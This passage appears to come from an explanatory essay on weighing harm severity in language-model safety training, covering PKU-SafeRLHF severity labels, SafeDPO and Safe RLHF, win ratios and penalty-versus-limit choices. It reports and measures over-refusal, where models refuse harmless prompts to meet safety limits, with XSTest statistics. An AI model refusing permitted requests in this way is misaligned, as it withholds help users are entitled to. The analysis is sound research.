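Both methods treat mild and severe harm alike. They also discard pairs with two unsafe responses, which causes the same problem as HelpSteer2's invalid pairs. If one response insults the reader and the other explains how to poison a city's water supply, the model learns nothing from the comparison. This matters because training doesn't always stop a model from giving unsafe responses, and when it fails, an insult is much less harmful than instructions for mass poisoning.

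### How severity levels could help

PKU-SafeRLHF labels each unsafe response as minor, moderate or severe. Its privacy examples, in that order, are revealing a friend's contact details, disclosing someone's health records and leaking millions of sensitive records. The levels depend on both how many people a harm affects and how bad it is for each of them. Severe harm must affect groups, and moderate harm can include an individual's death, so the lethal dose in the earlier examples would count as moderate.

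The cost model that Ji and colleagues trained on this dataset uses only whether a response is harmful, not the severity levels. A developer could use the levels by giving each one its own penalty in *BSO*'s formula. With $\lambda = 0.1$, penalties of 0.3, 1 and 2 would make minor, moderate and severe harms rarer by factors of about 20, 22,000 and 485 million. A developer could also keep the pairs with two unsafe responses and mark the one with the less severe harm as the winner. A third option is to set separate limits, such as one minor harm per 100 responses and one severe harm per million, so that a reduction in minor harms could never offset an increase in severe ones.

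All of this depends on recognizing severity. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished safe from unsafe responses with 93 percent accuracy, but it was less reliable at telling levels of severity apart. It correctly labeled 85 percent of moderate cases, 64 percent of severe ones and 47 percent of minor ones. It also wrongly labeled 2.65 percent of non-severe cases as severe. That is 26,500 times a limit of one per million, so false alarms would far outnumber real severe cases. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the test data contained many harmful prompts, but people would still have to check the flagged responses.

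### The cost in refused questions

A model can meet a safety limit by refusing questions that merely sound dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal. The XSTest benchmark measures this with 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, and 200 unsafe ones. Kim and colleagues used it to compare several ways of training the same model, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

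| Training method | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Unsafe prompts answered safely |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO without pairs whose winner is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO refused 23 more harmless prompts and gave 31 fewer harmful answers. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful the 31 answers were, which a safe-or-unsafe label does not record. A model with a perfect score on 200 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent, which would be far too high for severe harm.

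Automated judges may miss some of the helpfulness lost in safety training. When five people rated responses to 100 questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, they gave SafeDPO and Safe RLHF similar scores for safety (0.943 and 0.932) and helpfulness (0.499 and 0.497). The model both methods started from scored only 0.43 for safety but 0.868 for helpfulness. GPT-4 had rated SafeDPO the most helpful, perhaps because GPT-4 favors safe answers even when asked about helpfulness. Some loss of helpfulness is intended, since many of the questions ask for help with something dangerous.

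Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict limit, but the training method probably contributes too. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026) compared methods across eight families of models. DPO and SafeDPO gave the fewest harmful answers, but both refused more harmless prompts and gave lower-quality responses. Since ordinary DPO has no safety limit, the limit alone cannot explain this. IPO, whose fixed target restricts how far training can lower a response's probability, rarely refused harmless prompts but was only slightly safer than the starting model.

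Cherednichenko and Klypa found that DPO and SafeDPO also lowered the probability of preferred responses. Their method, Suan, gives the most weight to pairs the model still gets wrong and pulls the probability of each response back toward its value under the reference policy. It was nearly as safe as DPO, without DPO's loss of quality or extra refusals. Some over-refusal therefore seems avoidable without loosening the safety goal. However, Suan does not distinguish between mild and severe harm either.

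### Strict priority and the win ratio

Clinical trials sometimes use a rule that needs neither a number for the severity of harm nor a separate limit on it. To calculate a win ratio, statisticians compare each treated patient with each untreated patient on the most serious outcome, such as death, and move to a less serious one, such as hospital stays, only if the two tie. The win ratio is the treatment's wins divided by its losses. Here is an invented trial with three patients.

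| Patient | Treatment | Outcome | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Survived | 3 |
| 2 | No | Died | 0 |
| 3 | No | Survived | 1 |

Patient 1, who was treated, beats Patient 2 because only Patient 1 survived, so their hospital stays aren't compared. Patients 1 and 3 both survived, so Patient 1 loses for having two more hospital stays. With one win and one loss, the treatment has a win ratio of 1, the same as if it made no difference. Death has absolute priority within a comparison, but the win ratio counts a win decided by death the same as a loss decided by two extra hospital stays.

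The same thing happens with language models. In Whitfill and Slocum's three-prompt example, a judge who always puts severe harm first would still give the model that fixes the medical error only one win out of three. SafeDPO's swapping rule is a two-level version of this priority, because it compares responses on safety first and considers helpfulness only between safe responses.

A developer could apply strict priority to whole models instead, by comparing their rates of severe harm and considering helpfulness only if the rates are equal. But exact ties are rare, so helpfulness would rarely matter. A model with 1.00 severe harms per million responses would beat one with 1.01, no matter how unhelpful it was, and a model that refused everything might beat both. No finite penalty for severe harm can represent this preference, which violates the continuity condition in Whitfill and Slocum's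 theorem.

Treating small differences in harm as ties can also create a cycle in which each model loses to another. Suppose three models cause 0, 0.6 and 1.2 severe harms per million responses, the more harmful ones are more helpful, and the developer ignores differences in harm below 1 per million. The third model then beats the second and the second beats the first, both on helpfulness, but the first beats the third on harm.

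### Caution when judges disagree

Distributional preference learning, the method Siththaranjan and colleagues used to make reward models more resistant to jailbreaks, treats disagreement as a warning. It scores each response by a low quantile of its estimated range of utilities, the value that only 1 percent of the range falls below. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with mean $\bar u(y)$ and variance $v(y)$, and the predicted preference probability is

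$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar u(y) - \bar u(y')}{\sqrt{v(y) + v(y')}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below $z$. The model learns a wide range for a response that sometimes beats strong alternatives and sometimes loses to weak ones. The other version gives a probability to each of several fixed utility values, so the range can have any shape.

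For a bell curve, the low quantile is the mean minus about 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose a harmful answer to a jailbreak has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, which is large because judges of helpfulness like the answer and judges of harmlessness don't. A refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its low quantile is −2.65, compared with −0.16 for the refusal.

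In the experiments described earlier, the method also detected that the training data mixed two standards, without labels showing which comparisons used which. But if every judge misses the harm, there is no disagreement to detect, and the method can also penalize answers that are merely controversial. Another difficulty is that a low quantile depends on utility levels, while comparisons reveal only differences. The table shows two versions of the Pell Grant example, both with the same utility differences as before.

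| Version | Answer | Richer 80% | Poorer 20% | Low quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grant is a bonus | Leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Mention it | −1 | 50 | −1 |
| Missing the grant is a disaster | Leave it out | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| | Mention it | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A cautious developer who knew these utilities would leave the grant out in the first version and mention it in the second. But students would make the same choices in both versions, so a method that learns only from comparisons cannot distinguish them.

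### Choosing between a price and a limit

If a severe harm counts as a loss of 1,000 units on a single scale, enough small improvements can outweigh it, and the developer has to defend that number. With a separate limit, the developer doesn't have to choose a weight for severe harm, but the limit can imply very inconsistent weights. Suppose a developer allows at most 10 severe harms per million responses and has three finished models to choose from.

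| Model | Severe harms per million | Average helpfulness | Net score, harm costs 1,000 | Net score, harm costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 0.70 | 0.690 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 0.90 | 0.890 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.690 | 0.68 |

The limit rules out Model 2, and Model 1 is the more helpful of the other two. Choosing Model 1 over Model 2 gives up 200,000 units of helpfulness per million responses to prevent 0.2 severe harms, or a million units per harm. Choosing Model 1 over Model 3 allows 9.8 more severe harms in exchange for 10,000 more units of helpfulness, or about 1,000 units per harm. No single penalty per severe harm makes Model 1 the best choice, because Model 2 is best if the penalty is below 21,000 units and Model 3 is best if it is higher.

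A developer who uses Safe RLHF can check whether the harm threshold is too loose by looking at $\kappa$, the weight on harm, when training ends. The threshold is too loose if $\kappa$ is so low that a few slightly better answers would make up for a severe harm. This check depends on the accuracy of the cost model, because a harm that the model underestimates can receive too small a penalty even when $\kappa$ is high.

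Giving severe harm a larger penalty works best when the harm is common, reversible and possible whichever way a decision goes. Most of the severe medical errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions. A limit that counts only harmful statements would miss these errors and encourage a model to say less. With a penalty, the developer can count omissions as well as harmful statements, and weigh both against the benefits of answering.

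A separate limit is better for harms that are irreversible or fall on people outside the conversation, such as the victims of a weapon, because labelers have no good way to score them. A strict limit also protects against mistakes in the reward model. If the reward model greatly overrates a dangerous answer, the extra reward can outweigh any fixed penalty but not a rule that forbids the answer. A limit on average harm gives less protection, since training will use up the allowed harm on the responses that the reward model rates most highly.

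Developers can use numerical penalties for minor and moderate harms and a separate limit for severe ones. They have to consider how widely people will use the model when they set that limit. A limit of one severe harm per million responses would allow 1,000 a day from a chatbot that writes a billion responses a day.
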